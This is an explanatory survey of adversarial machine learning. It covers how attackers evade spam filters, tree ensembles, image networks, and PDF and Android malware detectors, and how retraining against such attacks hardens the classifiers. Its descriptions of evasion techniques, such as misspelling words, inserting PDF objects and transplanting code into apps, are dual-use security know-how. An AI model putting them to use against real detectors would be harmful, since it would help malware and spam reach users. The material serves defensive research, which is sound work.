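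Teo and colleagues tested the method on data from a spam competition, with 4,000 training emails, 7,500 test emails and more than 200,000 features. An ordinary SVM classified 74.75% of the test emails correctly. Training against the deletion of up to 14 words raised this to 81.73%, and training against changes in the counts of up to 10 words, by factors between 0.5 and 8, raised it to 83.71%. Nobody had altered the test emails to evade these classifiers, so the figures do not measure resistance to an attacker who reacts to the filter.

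### Experiments with RAD

Li and colleagues tested RAD against such an attacker, using email from the Enron corpus, a large collection of messages written by employees of the energy company, and handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. Their simulated attacker tries to lower the classifier's score and to keep the cost of the changes small. The cost of turning $x_i$ into $x$ was

$$c(x,x_i)=\exp\Big(\lambda\sqrt{\|x-x_i\|^2+1}\Big)$$

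A small $\lambda$ describes an attacker who will rewrite almost anything to get through, and a large $\lambda$ one who gives up early.

The comparison with SMA used Enron mail with only 30 yes/no features, because SMA could not handle many more. Li and colleagues measured the F1 score, which combines the share of blocked messages that are spam with the share of all spam that the filter blocks. RAD came close to SMA, particularly when the attacker faced more than a slight penalty for editing, and took far less time. An SVM without retraining did much worse under attack. On this small problem, RAD lost little by minimising an upper bound instead of the risk itself. Nobody could run the same comparison with thousands of features, so it is unknown whether the gap stays small on larger problems.

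Li and colleagues applied RAD to naive Bayes, logistic regression, an SVM and a three-layer neural network, using 2,000 yes/no word features. All four became much harder to evade. The neural network was the weakest on these features, although it had not been on continuous ones. They also tried a version with more than two categories on digits, in which the attacker altered malicious images of 1 and 4 to make the classifier label them as 2 or 7. After retraining, both the SVM and the neural network classified nearly all the altered digits correctly.

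Retraining never significantly reduced clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on items that nobody has altered to evade detection, and sometimes improved it, which Li and colleagues called surprising. As the one-score example shows, retraining can block legitimate mail, but only if legitimate messages lie in the region that the simulated attacks reach. Apparently few did in the Enron collection.

To save time, a defender can group similar malicious items and attack only the centre of each group. On the Enron data, this shortened the running time and left accuracy fairly stable. But it weakens the guarantee, because the best attack on a group's centre may not be the best attack on each item in the group.

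In most of these tests the attacker followed the same model that had produced the training examples, which favours the defence, as it did in Dalvi and colleagues' experiments. Li and colleagues therefore also tested the defender with a wrong cost model. In one test on Enron mail, RAD trained against the exponential cost above while the attacker's cost was quadratic, and the retrained filter still performed well. The error was mild, though, because both costs rise with the distance between the original and the altered vector. They therefore rank alterations in the same order, and the two attackers differ mainly in how much they will alter the original.

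The other test changed the order too. RAD again trained against the exponential cost, but the attacker's cost function assigned a low cost to replacing a word with a close equivalent, as when a spammer writes "claerance" for "clearance". Li and colleagues reported that RAD was robust to this error as well. In both tests, the attacker still edited the same list of word features that the defender had used in training.

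## How the evasive examples are computed

Researchers usually formulate RAD's attack oracle as an optimisation problem. For each malicious training item, the oracle searches for an altered version that evades the classifier without differing too much from the original.

### What the attacker wants

Li and Vorobeychik describe two forms of the problem. In the budget form, which SMA used, the attacker makes the cheapest change that gets through, or sends the original if that change costs more than a budget $b$:

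$$\min_{x'}\ c(x',x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f_\beta(x')\le 0\ \text{ and }\ c(x',x)\le b$$

Here $c(x',x)$ is the cost of turning the original $x$ into $x'$. In the trade-off form, the attacker weighs a more innocent score against the cost of reaching it:

$$\min_{x'}\ \min\{0,f_\beta(x')\}+c(x',x)$$

Scores above zero count as zero because a blocked message earns nothing, however close it came to passing.

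Suppose a spam message scores 1, and each of three innocent words would lower its score by 1.2 at a cost of 0.5. In the budget form, an attacker with a budget of 0.5 or more adds one word, reaches −0.2 and stops. In the trade-off form, the attacker minimizes the score plus the cost, and doing nothing counts as zero. Adding one word gives −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3, which is worse than doing nothing, but adding all three gives −2.6 + 1.5 = −1.1, so the attacker adds all three. The resulting example is further into the legitimate side of the boundary, so a filter retrained on it has to move the boundary further. Even so, Li and colleagues found that RAD's results depended little on the choice of attack model.

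The trade-off formula is awkward to search because it gives no credit for lowering a score that stays above zero. Li and colleagues therefore minimise a simpler quantity:

$$Q(x')=f_\beta(x')+c(x',x)$$

If the best $x'$ still has a score of zero or more, the oracle returns the original. They proved that if some modified example is better for the attacker than the original, minimising $Q$ finds one that is equally good. With continuous features and a linear classifier, their cost functions give $Q$ a single minimum, which standard methods find quickly. Yes/no features and neural networks need a different kind of search.

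### Changing one feature at a time

Li and colleagues propose a search called coordinate greedy. It starts from some feature vector and picks a feature at random. It tries every value of that feature, keeps the one that gives the lowest $Q$, and picks another feature. It stops when $Q$ no longer improves noticeably.

Consider a filter that looks at three words. It treats "free" as a sign of spam, and it treats "meeting" and "agenda" as a strong sign of legitimate mail only when they occur together. The spam message contains "free" but neither of the other words, and each change to the message carries a penalty of 0.5.

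| "free" | "meeting" | "agenda" | Score | Cost | $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 (original) |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1.8 | 1.5 | −0.3 |

Suppose the search starts at the original message and picks "meeting" first. Adding it would raise $Q$ from 2.0 to 2.3, so the search leaves it out. The search then picks "free", and removing that word lowers $Q$ to 1.7. Adding either of the other words would now raise $Q$ to 2.0, so the search is stuck. The score is still 1.2, so the oracle returns the original message, just as it would if no disguise were worthwhile.

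The remedy is to run the search several times from random starting points and keep the best result. If a run starts with "free" and "meeting" present and picks "agenda" next, $Q$ drops from 2.3 to 0.0, and removing "free" then lowers it to −0.3, the lowest value in the table. In this example, a random start leads to the best disguise half the time, so ten starts all miss it about once in a thousand attempts. Li and colleagues found that with real classifiers, misses also became rare after a few restarts, for both yes/no and continuous features. In the worst case, though, the number of restarts needed can grow exponentially.

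### Why the best evasion is hard to find

Dalvi and colleagues linked the search for the lowest-cost evasion to the knapsack problem, which shows that the search can be hard even against a linear classifier. In the knapsack problem, a hiker has items of various weights and values and wants to carry the most valuable set that the knapsack can hold. This is the same as leaving behind the least valuable set whose total weight covers the excess over the limit. For spam, each item is a possible change to a message, its weight is the amount by which the change lowers the message's score, and its value is the cost of the change. The excess weight is the gap between the message's score and the threshold. A method that always found the lowest-cost evasion quickly would therefore solve every knapsack problem quickly, so the search is NP-hard.

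The problem is difficult because each change must be made completely or not at all. Lowd and Meek showed that if features are continuous and cost is proportional to the size of each change, the attacker needs to alter only one feature, the one with the highest ratio of weight to cost. The trade-off form is also easy for a linear classifier if the total cost is the sum of the costs of the separate changes, because the attacker can decide on each feature separately and make every change that lowers the score by more than its cost.

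Proposition 4.2 of Li and colleagues gives the exact term to add to RAD's bound when the search can miss the best attack. Let $M$ be the number of malicious training items and $p_L$ the probability that a search with $L$ random starts returns something worse than the best attack. Let $L_{A,01}$ be the adversarial risk when each misclassified item counts as exactly 1. Then, with probability at least $1-p$,

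$$\min_\beta L_{A,01}(\beta)\ \le\ L_N(\beta)+\delta(p)$$

$$\delta(p)=M p_L+\frac{\sqrt{(\ln p)^2-8Mp_L\ln p}-\ln p}{2}$$

where the training loss $L_N$ uses a loss function that is never smaller than the error count, such as the hinge loss. The term $Mp_L$ is the expected number of misses, and the fraction allows for bad luck. With 1,000 malicious items and 95% confidence, a search that misses once in 1,000 attempts adds about 5.4 errors to the bound. If it misses one time in ten, it adds 126.

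RAD stops in the first round in which the search finds nothing new, so it is more likely to stop in a round with many misses. The proposition does not account for this, because it assumes that the misses are independent of everything else in the last round. A cautious defender would therefore attack the final classifier again with many more restarts after RAD stops.

### When swapping words costs less than the distance

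Even a perfect search gives the wrong answer if the cost function is wrong. Lowd and Meek's cost function, which most later work copied or adapted, adds up the changes to the features:

$$c(x',x)=\sum_i a_i\,|x'_i-x_i|$$

The weight $a_i$ represents how important feature $i$ is to the attacker. If all weights are 1, replacing "money" with "cash" has a cost of 2, because one word disappears and another appears. Deleting "money" has a cost of only 1, even though the deletion may ruin the sales pitch and the replacement barely changes it.

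Li and Vorobeychik call such replacements feature cross-substitution. To price them, they assign each feature $i$ a group $F_i$ of features that can stand in for it, such as synonyms or misspellings, and use the cost

$$c(x',x)=\sum_i\ \min_{j\in F_i:\ x'_j\ne x_j} a_i\,|x'_j-x_i|$$

A feature adds nothing to the cost if nothing in its group has changed. When "cash" replaces "money", the cost is the difference between the new value of "cash" and the old value of "money", which is 0 because both values are 1. Deleting "money" without a replacement still has a cost of 1. On Enron mail, the cost of evasion was much lower under this function than under the plain distance, and the difference grew with the size of the groups. A defender who uses the plain distance will therefore wrongly conclude that many attacks exceed the attacker's budget.

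The same problem arises outside email. On a Unix system, "cat file1 > file2" copies a file just as "cp file1 file2" does, so an attacker can easily evade a malicious-script detector that checks for only one of these commands.

Cross-substitution also makes it risky to discard features that contribute little to accuracy, which engineers often do to keep the classifier from fitting chance patterns. If they discard "cash" and keep "money", a spammer can replace "money" with "cash", which the filter ignores. In Li and Vorobeychik's experiments, the classifiers with the fewest errors tended to use more features under attack than on unaltered data. As a simple remedy, they replaced each group of interchangeable features with a single feature that records whether any member is present. This often beat two earlier game-based methods on Enron mail but did relatively poorly on Ling-Spam.

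Assuming that substitutions never hurt the attacker is the opposite mistake, because a message full of misspellings may pass the filter but put off its readers. Researchers had to observe people to find out which edits they make.

### Oracles fitted to people

For *Behavioral Experiments in Email Filter Evasion*, Ke, Li and Vorobeychik (2016) recruited 265 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In each task, a participant edited one of ten spam or phishing emails and had 20 attempts to get it past a naive Bayes filter that used 500 words as features. Participants earned $1 to $5 per task, with more for keeping their best successful version closer to the original. They completed 482 tasks.

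The filter blocked 77% of the participants' submissions. When the researchers made it reverse 10% of its decisions at random, it blocked 82%, and the participants' average score fell from 26.9 to 20.3. Emails were also harder to disguise when the filter used more of their words as features, which supports the warning against discarding features.

Synonyms made up less than 3% of participants' edits. Changes of one or two characters made up over 45%, although some of these were accidental, since many short words differ by only a letter or two. Half of the tasks used a scoring rule that did not penalise substitutions. With the steady filter, participants averaged 30.1 under that rule and 24.0 under the plain distance. With the noisy filter, the difference almost disappeared.

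Ke and colleagues then fitted a model of this behaviour. For each of the filter's features, an SVM predicts whether the participant will change it next, using the two previous submissions, the feedback on them and the participant's demographics. Other SVMs predict whether a deleted word will get a substitute. The predictions were over 97% accurate on average, but this is weaker evidence for the model if most features stay the same from one attempt to the next. Simulated participants also reproduced the scores, averaging 29.9 against the steady filter and 20.8 against the noisy one, which is better evidence.

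Li and colleagues used this model as the attack oracle in RAD. They ran it for up to ten steps on each malicious item to generate evasive examples, and compared the retrained SVM with an ordinary one. The retrained SVM caught clearly more of the disguised emails, both in the participants' submissions and in Enron mail that the model had altered. Li and colleagues published these results only as curves. They also found that people were much weaker attackers than the optimising search, and concluded that simulated attacks probably overstate the risk in many settings.

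That conclusion is based on paid amateurs who had 20 attempts each, while a professional spammer can test thousands of messages. The participants had also edited their emails to pass a different filter, before the retrained classifier existed. Their submissions therefore show how well the retrained classifier handles attacks aimed at another filter, but not what people would do to evade it.

A defender seldom knows an attacker's aims, so Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks*, draw the attacker's utilities, and its beliefs about the classifier, from probability distributions. They solve the attacker's problem separately for each draw, which gives a range of plausible attacks instead of a single best one. Their example is a classifier that uses 76 yes/no features to sort programs into benign software and three kinds of malware. Without protection,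 its accuracy dropped from 69% to 53% when an attacker could change one feature, and to 42% when it could change four.

### Exact attacks on tree ensembles

A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as "is this pixel darker than 0.4?", and ends at a leaf that holds a number. A tree ensemble adds up the numbers from hundreds of trees. These classifiers are popular in industry, but their score changes in jumps, so an attacker has no gradient to follow. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, proved that even deciding whether any input gets a positive score from an ensemble is NP-complete. They still found exact attacks on ensembles of ordinary size.

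Their method relies on the fact that a tree only compares features with fixed thresholds. If the ensemble compares a pixel with 0.3 and 0.7, every value between those two has the same effect, so the attacker need consider only the nearest edge of each interval. Kantchelian and colleagues write the search as a mixed-integer linear program, the kind of problem that SMA also solves:

1. A 0-or-1 variable records the answer to each threshold question, and constraints rule out contradictions, such as a pixel that is below 0.3 but not below 0.7.
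2. Another variable for each leaf records whether the input ends there. Constraints activate exactly one leaf per tree and tie it to the answers that lead to it.
3. A final constraint requires the numbers at the active leaves to add up to the wrong category.
4. The solver minimises the distance from the original input, which it can calculate from the answers in step 1.

One comparison covered several kinds of classifier, tested on handwritten 2s and 6s from MNIST. A boosted ensemble, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, had 1,000 trees and an error rate of 0.25%. A random forest, whose trees are trained separately, had 80 trees and an error rate of 0.20%. Yet both were easier to evade than every other classifier in the comparison, including two linear ones that made six times as many errors. This held for all four measures of distance: the number of changed pixels,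 the total change, the straight-line distance and the largest change to any pixel.

The exact solver was too slow to generate training data, so retraining used a greedy search that repeatedly makes the most damaging change to a single pixel. Before each tree was added, the search altered up to 28 of the 784 pixels in each of the 11,876 training images to make the current ensemble as wrong as possible. The next tree was trained on the original images and the altered ones, which kept their correct labels. Over 1,000 rounds, this produced more than 11 million evasive examples, but the training set never exceeded 24,000 images because each batch replaced the last. RAD's guarantee does not apply here because it requires every old attack to stay in the data.

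The hardened ensemble used deeper trees and had an error rate of 0.20%. On 1,990 test images, that is about one error fewer than the original ensemble, so retraining did not reduce clean accuracy in this test. The hardened ensemble was also the hardest classifier to evade, measured by the number of changed pixels. But the solver could no longer prove that its change was the smallest possible, even after a day on one image. Kantchelian and colleagues reported the best attack found within an hour, so the true minimum may be smaller and the improvement somewhat less than it appears.

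The hardened ensemble was significantly easier to evade than the original by the other three measures of distance. The unfinished searches cannot explain this result, because a better search could only find smaller changes. An attacker who changes many pixels slightly would do better against the hardened ensemble than against the original.

### Following the gradient

The score of a neural network usually changes smoothly with its inputs, so an attacker can calculate how a slight change to each feature would affect the loss. The list of these slopes is the gradient. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, uses it once:

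$$x'=x+\varepsilon\cdot\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, l(f_\beta(x),y)\big)$$

The method moves each feature by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction increases the loss. If the loss were linear in the features, this would increase it as much as possible without moving any feature by more than $\varepsilon$. The attacker faces no penalty for changes within that limit. In one of Gallego and colleagues' examples, the method cut a network's accuracy on handwritten digits from 99% to 62%.

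The loss usually curves, so its gradient at the starting point can be misleading a short distance away. A multi-step attack takes several smaller steps, recalculating the gradient after each one and moving any feature that has passed the limit back to it. Madry and colleagues used this attack for adversarial training in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). They use Danskin's theorem to justify updating the network on the attacked inputs. Under the theorem, if the functions are smooth enough, the gradient of the loss at the worst permitted input gives a direction in which the worst-case loss falls. This requires finding that worst input, which a multi-step attack only approximates.

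Recent methods for spam filters and similar classifiers also rely on smooth functions. *A Single-Loop Gradient Algorithm for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization via Smooth Approximation* (2025) replaces the attacker's problem with a smooth approximation and follows its gradient. Wei and colleagues (2026) used a closed formula, so they didn't need a search.

### Training that weakens the attack

A ten-step attack needs ten gradient calculations for each training example, so one-step attacks are attractive for large image collections. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that training against a one-step attack can lower the training loss without making the network correct on every permitted alteration. The loss can instead become so sharply curved around each training image that the gradient no longer points to damaging changes, a problem called gradient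 masking. The one-step attack then produces harmless examples that the network classifies correctly, while stronger attacks still work.

Gradient masking occurred in two large networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs. On an ordinary Inception v3 network, the one-step attack caused on average 19% of the loss that a multi-step attack could cause. On the same kind of network after one-step adversarial training, it caused 7%. The gradient was larger after this training but pointed in directions less useful to the attack.

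The clearest evidence comes from attacks computed on one network and used against another. The table gives the percentage of altered images each network misclassified under the same one-step attack.

| Network under attack | Attack computed on the network itself | Attack computed on an undefended Inception v4 |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary training | 69.6 | 43.8 |
| Inception v3, adversarial training | 26.6 | 36.3 |
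| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary training | 50.7 | 38.0 |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarial training | 21.4 | 31.0 |

An attacker who knows everything about a network should do at least as well as one who works from a different network. This was true of the two ordinary networks, but the adversarially trained ones misclassified more examples when the attacker worked from a different network. Testing them only with the attack used in training would have made them look much safer than they were. Tramèr and colleagues also overcame the gradient masking by taking a small random step before computing the gradient.

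Their remedy is to add examples computed on other, fixed networks. Training cannot weaken those attacks because it does not change the networks that produce them. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) instead adds penalties to the training loss that discourage masking, and reports that the resulting networks withstand both one-step and multi-step attacks. Multi-step training is safer, but *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2019) reports that it can end in the same kind of false minimum.

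Gradient masking also matters for the bound on RAD, because the probability $p_L$ of missing the best attack depends on the classifier. Retraining favours classifiers on which the search finds little, and on some of them the search may be missing strong attacks. RAD reduces this risk by keeping the attacks from earlier rounds, when the search may still have worked well. But a defender who measures $p_L$ on the first classifier and assumes it holds for the last may underestimate the risk.

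## Modelled attacks and attacks on real files

The attack oracles described so far use feature-space attacks, which are modelled attacks that edit the feature vector directly. A realizable attack alters the actual file or message while preserving its malicious function, as a real attacker must. RAD can use either as its oracle. Defenders usually choose feature-space attacks because computing one takes a fraction of a second, while altering a real program and checking that it still runs can take minutes. They assume that a classifier hardened against feature-space attacks will also withstand realizable ones. Researchers have tested that assumption mainly on PDF and Android malware.

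### Why feature vectors and files do not match

In a photograph the pixels are the features, so every altered vector is itself a picture. Programs and documents are different, because the software that extracts their features discards most of the file. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) explains that many files can share one vector, and many vectors match no file. An attacker who has computed the ideal vector may therefore have no way to turn it into a file. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) gives an example. Adding an object to a PDF makes the file larger, so a modelled attack that adds the object and also reduces the file size may describe a PDF that nobody can produce.

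As with word substitutions in spam, the distance between two vectors is a poor measure of how difficult an attack is to carry out. A malware author can insert many instructions that do nothing, which changes a large number of features but leaves the malware intact. Removing a single JavaScript tag changes the vector very little but may stop the malware from working.

Even when the attacker can produce a desired feature, other features often come with it. New code needs valid parameters and imported libraries, which add what Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. If the original feature vector is $x$ and the attacker wants to change it by $\delta$, the finished file has the vector $x+\delta+\eta$, where $\eta$ is the change from side effects. Suppose a feature would lower an app's score by 0.8, but the only code that produces it also adds two features that raise the score by 0.3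 and 0.2. The score then falls by only 0.3. Side effects can also help the attacker. In software, it is usually impossible to calculate them exactly in advance.

Pierazzi and colleagues list four constraints on any realizable attack:

1. The attacker must be able to carry out the edits automatically.
2. The altered file must keep the behaviour that matters to the attacker.
3. It must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
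4. It must survive preprocessing, such as the removal of unused code, before it reaches the classifier.

They proved that a realizable attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists within the limits these constraints imply. The existence of such a feature-space attack guarantees a realizable one if the attacker can set every feature to any permitted value, as with pixels, but not in general.

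Retraining on feature-space attacks can thus go wrong in two ways. The oracle may return vectors that don't correspond to any working file, and training on them moves the boundary to stop attacks that nobody can carry out, which sometimes causes harmless files to be misclassified. The oracle may also miss working files whose vectors lie too far from the original, and RAD's bound does not cover those files.

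### Four PDF detectors and a real attack

Tong and colleagues measured how much this matters for PDF malware. A PDF consists of objects, such as pages, fonts and scripts, that refer to one another, and software can arrange these references as a tree. Two of the four detectors in the study, SL2013 and Hidost, use yes/no features that each record whether the file contains a certain path through this tree, such as /OpenAction/JS, which leads to a script that runs when somebody opens the file. SL2013 has 6,087 such features. Hidost, which merges paths that have the same meaning, has 961.

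The other two detectors are versions of PDFRate, which uses a file's content and metadata, including its size, its author's name and counts of certain keywords. PDFRate-R uses 135 numerical features, and PDFRate-B records only whether each of them is zero. All four detectors are SVMs with curved boundaries, trained on 5,586 malicious and 4,476 benign PDFs.

For the realizable attack, Tong and colleagues used EvadeML, a program by Xu, Qi and Evans that inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a malicious PDF. It keeps the most promising variants and edits them again, for up to 20 generations. A sandbox, an isolated system for running suspicious files safely, checks that each variant still behaves maliciously.

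The study compared each original detector with two retrained versions. One used RAD's loop with a feature-space oracle, which used coordinate greedy search to minimise the detector's score plus $\lambda$ times the squared distance from the original. The other used EvadeML as the oracle. Because EvadeML is slow, it attacked only 40 malicious training files, called seeds, in each round. Tong and colleagues then tested every finished detector with a new run of EvadeML, starting from 100 seeds held out of training. The table gives the percentage of these seeds for which EvadeML failed. The last column is for a refined feature-space model that holds certain features fixed.

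| Detector | No retraining | Retrained on feature-space attacks | Retrained on EvadeML | Retrained on feature-space attacks, some features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16 | 62 | 96 | 87 |
| Hidost | 2 | 70 | 98 | 100 |
| PDFRate-R | 2 | 100 | 96 | – |
| PDFRate-B | 100 | 100 | 100 (none needed) | 100 |

For the two structure-based detectors, retraining on feature-space attacks helped a great deal, but EvadeML still succeeded on 38% and 30% of the seeds. Retraining on EvadeML produced a much more robust detector from the same features, so the features were not the cause. With 100 test seeds, chance could move a figure such as 62% by about ten points either way, far less than the gap between 62% and 96%.

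Xu and colleagues originally reported that EvadeML defeated SL2013 every time. Tong and colleagues found an error in the program that made it evaluate the wrong feature vectors. Their figure of 16% comes from the corrected version.

The detectors retrained on EvadeML had an advantage in this test because the defender knew the attacker's program and its settings. SL2013 still needed ten rounds of retraining before EvadeML found no new evasions for the 40 training seeds, and the attack began to fail often only after the sixth.

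For PDFRate, by contrast, feature-space retraining made PDFRate-R fully robust to EvadeML, slightly better than retraining on EvadeML itself. PDFRate-B, which uses coarser yes/no features, withstood every attack without retraining, which Tong and colleagues called one of their great surprises. It was as robust as the other detectors were after ten rounds of retraining. A plausible reason is that inserting and deleting objects easily changes a count, but a yes/no feature changes only when the count reaches or leaves zero.

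### Losses where false positives must be rare

Feature-space retraining also made the detectors worse on unaltered files, though the decline is hard to see in the usual summary measure, the AUC. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. After this retraining, it stayed above 99% for SL2013 and Hidost and fell just below 99% for PDFRate-R.

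An antivirus program checks far more benign files than malicious ones, so its false positive rate has to be very low. The AUC gives little weight to performance at such low rates. A detector that caught no malware at false positive rates below 1%, and all of it above 1%, would still have an AUC of 99%. The retrained detectors lost the most performance at these low rates. Hidost caught significantly less malware at false positive rates below 1%, and PDFRate-R at rates below about 1.5%. PDFRate-B was noticeably worse at very low rates after retraining, without becoming more robust to EvadeML.

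Tong and colleagues made the modelled attacker more aggressive by lowering $\lambda$ for SL2013 from 0.05 to 0.005, but robustness rose only slightly and performance on unaltered files dropped substantially. Retraining on EvadeML hardly reduced that performance, and the retrained Hidost caught more malware than the original at false positive rates close to zero.

### Conserved features

Tong and colleagues concluded that the feature-space model lacked any connection to how malware works. To supply one, they defined conserved features, which an attacker cannot change on their own without destroying the malicious function. They found them by experiment:

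1. Delete one object from a malicious PDF and run the result in the sandbox. If the file still behaves maliciously, the object's structural path is not conserved.
2. For each path that remains, replace the object with one from a benign PDF and run the file again. If it still behaves maliciously, the path is not conserved.
3. Combine the results from all the malicious PDFs. Drop a path, and the paths that depend on it, if the number of files that can do without it is at least three times the number that need it.

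This procedure left eight conserved features for SL2013 and seven for Hidost. A further comparison of feature values gave four for PDFRate-B. About half of the conserved features involve JavaScript. Others, such as /Pages, are ordinary parts of a PDF, but removing them can break the script.

Statistical methods do not find these conserved features. When the researchers limited a linear SVM to eight of SL2013's features, only three of the eight were conserved, and the SVM needed 510 features to include all the conserved ones. Standard training favours the features that best separate malicious files from benign ones. Some of these, such as whether a PDF names its author, merely reflect attackers' laziness and are easy for an attacker to change.

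The refined oracle solves the same problem as before but leaves the set $S$ of conserved features alone:

$$\min_{x'}\ f_\beta(x')+\lambda\|x'-x\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad x'_i=x_i\ \text{ for every } i\in S$$

With this one constraint, feature-space retraining raised SL2013's robustness to 87% instead of 62%, and Hidost's to 100% instead of 70%. It also removed much of the loss at low false positive rates. The AUC was above 99.9% for SL2013 and about 99.8% for Hidost.

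A more restricted attacker produces a stronger detector, probably because the unrestricted oracle often deletes the script itself. RAD then trains the detector to block vectors that no longer contain anything harmful, so the detector comes to rely less on the script, which a real attacker has to keep.

Conserved features alone make a poor detector. An SVM that used only SL2013's eight conserved features resisted every EvadeML attack but did badly on ordinary files at low false positive rates. A simpler rule, which blocks any PDF containing JavaScript, flagged 4% of benign files and missed 14% of malicious ones, while the SVM missed 11% at the same false positive rate.

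The benefit also depends on exactly which features are held fixed. When Tong and colleagues fixed only the JavaScript features, as an expert might have done without the experiment, SL2013 reached 100%, but Hidost reached only 53%, less than with no fixed features. The same sandbox both identified the conserved features and decided whether EvadeML's variants were still malicious. If it fails to detect a kind of malicious behaviour, the procedure will not find the features that behaviour depends on.

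### Attacks that were not used in retraining

Tong and colleagues had so far tested every detector with EvadeML. When they attacked the same detectors with other methods, without retraining them again, the ranking reversed.

MalGAN is a neural network that learns which features to add to malware so that a detector labels it benign. Against it, the detectors retrained on EvadeML had a robustness of 0% in most cases, while those retrained on the feature-space model with conserved features blocked every attempt. MalGAN produced altered feature vectors, not PDFs, but Tong and colleagues counted it as realizable because it only adds features, and an attacker can add the corresponding objects to a PDF.

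Another attack, Mimicry+, makes a malicious file resemble the PDFs that the detector scores as most benign. Most of its files evaded the PDFRate-R detector that had been so robust to EvadeML, but the version retrained on feature-space attacks remained robust.

Tong and colleagues also designed an attack on the conserved features themselves. It exploits a bug in their PDFRate implementation that keeps the feature extractor from registering important keywords. A detector using only conserved features detected none of these attacks. PDFRate-R retrained on EvadeML detected 30%, and both PDFRate versions retrained on ordinary feature-space attacks detected 100%. PDFRate-B retrained with conserved features held fixed still detected 98%, although the attack had removed the features that its training treated as unchangeable. The fixed features had evidently shaped the training attacks without making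 the detector rely on them alone.

How EvadeML works suggests why retraining on it gave such narrow protection. It stops as soon as one variant evades the classifier, so its examples tend to lie just past the current decision boundary, where its own edits can reach. The feature-space oracle can change almost any combination of features and starts from several random points, so its examples are probably more varied.

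Two details of the study weaken the comparison somewhat. Only EvadeML was limited to 40 seeds, so part of the difference may come from the number of training attacks rather than their kind. Also, PDFRate-B needed no retraining against EvadeML, so it had not been retrained when other attacks defeated it. The evidence that retraining on a real attack can protect against little else therefore comes from the other three detectors.

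### Android malware

Pierazzi and colleagues showed that the number of changed features can be a misleading measure of robustness. Their attack copies code from benign Android apps into a malicious one, where the copied code never runs. They tried it on DREBIN, a detector that applies a linear SVM to yes/no features such as permissions and web addresses, and on Sec-SVM, a hardened version. Instead of retraining, Sec-SVM caps the weight of every feature so that an attacker has to change more of them.

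The data comprised about 170,000 apps. Before any attack, DREBIN detected 5,330 of the 5,952 malicious test apps and Sec-SVM detected 4,108, so hardening had already reduced detection considerably. The attack then found an evasive version of every detected app that the code-transplanting software could process. Most took less than 100 seconds each, and none took more than about 33 minutes. Evading Sec-SVM required adding more features, but the finished apps differed little in size and other statistics from those that evaded DREBIN. One piece of transplanted code can bring in many features at once, so the extra changes took the attacker almost no additional effort.

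The 100% success rate excludes apps on which the software failed, and this omission may be larger than it appears. Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) found in *DroidBreaker* that existing realizable attacks on Android detectors remain largely impractical. Transplanting whole modules adds many side-effect features and often makes the app impossible to build.

The largest study of hardening on Android is *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, by Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024). They trained more than 1,000 detectors over more than six months, using adversarial training, to which RAD's guarantee does not apply. They compared two sets of yes/no features. The DREBIN set has 10,000, of which any one app contains few, and the RAMDA set has 379. They used two realizable attacks. PK-Greedy, the attack by Pierazzi and colleagues, assumes full knowledge of the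 detector, while EvadeDroid assumes none. They also trained on feature-space attacks, including JSMA, which usually pushes examples only slightly past the decision boundary.

The table shows how much training raised the neural networks' detection rate for altered malware, in percentage points. Each JSMA row used the same limit on feature changes as the row above it, in both training and testing.

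| Attack used in training | DREBIN features, PK-Greedy test | DREBIN features, EvadeDroid test | RAMDA features, PK-Greedy test | RAMDA features, EvadeDroid test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PK-Greedy | 63.6 | 0.3 | 63.2 | 31.0 |
| JSMA, same limit | 59.3 | 48.4 | 47.8 | 61.0 |
| EvadeDroid | 0.0 | 17.7 | 86.0 | 84.8 |
| JSMA, same limit | 36.3 | 50.9 | 51.2 | 65.4 |

On the DREBIN features, the pattern resembles the one in PDF malware. Training on PK-Greedy protected well against PK-Greedy but hardly at all against EvadeDroid, while training on JSMA helped against both. On the RAMDA features, however, training on EvadeDroid gave the best protection against either attack. Bostani and colleagues' explanation is that training helps when the training attack alters the same features as the later attack, and that with only 379 features, the training attacks cover more of the detector's weak points.

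The one consistent advantage of training on realizable attacks was that it did little harm to performance on unaltered apps. A linear SVM on DREBIN features had an F1 score of 86.1 before hardening. Training on a strong feature-space attack lowered this to 72.6, while training on PK-Greedy lowered it only to 85.1. But the SVM trained on PK-Greedy gained only 9.7 points against PK-Greedy and 0.6 against EvadeDroid, while the one trained on the feature-space attack gained 46.1 and 49.0. For neural networks, none of the training attacks lowered the score on unaltered apps by more than about 1.5 points.

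EvadeDroid, which uses no knowledge of the detector, was often more effective against hardened networks than PK-Greedy, which uses full knowledge. The two attacks edit apps differently, so full knowledge does not make PK-Greedy the worst case. A defender who tests only against the best-informed attacker may therefore overestimate a detector's robustness.

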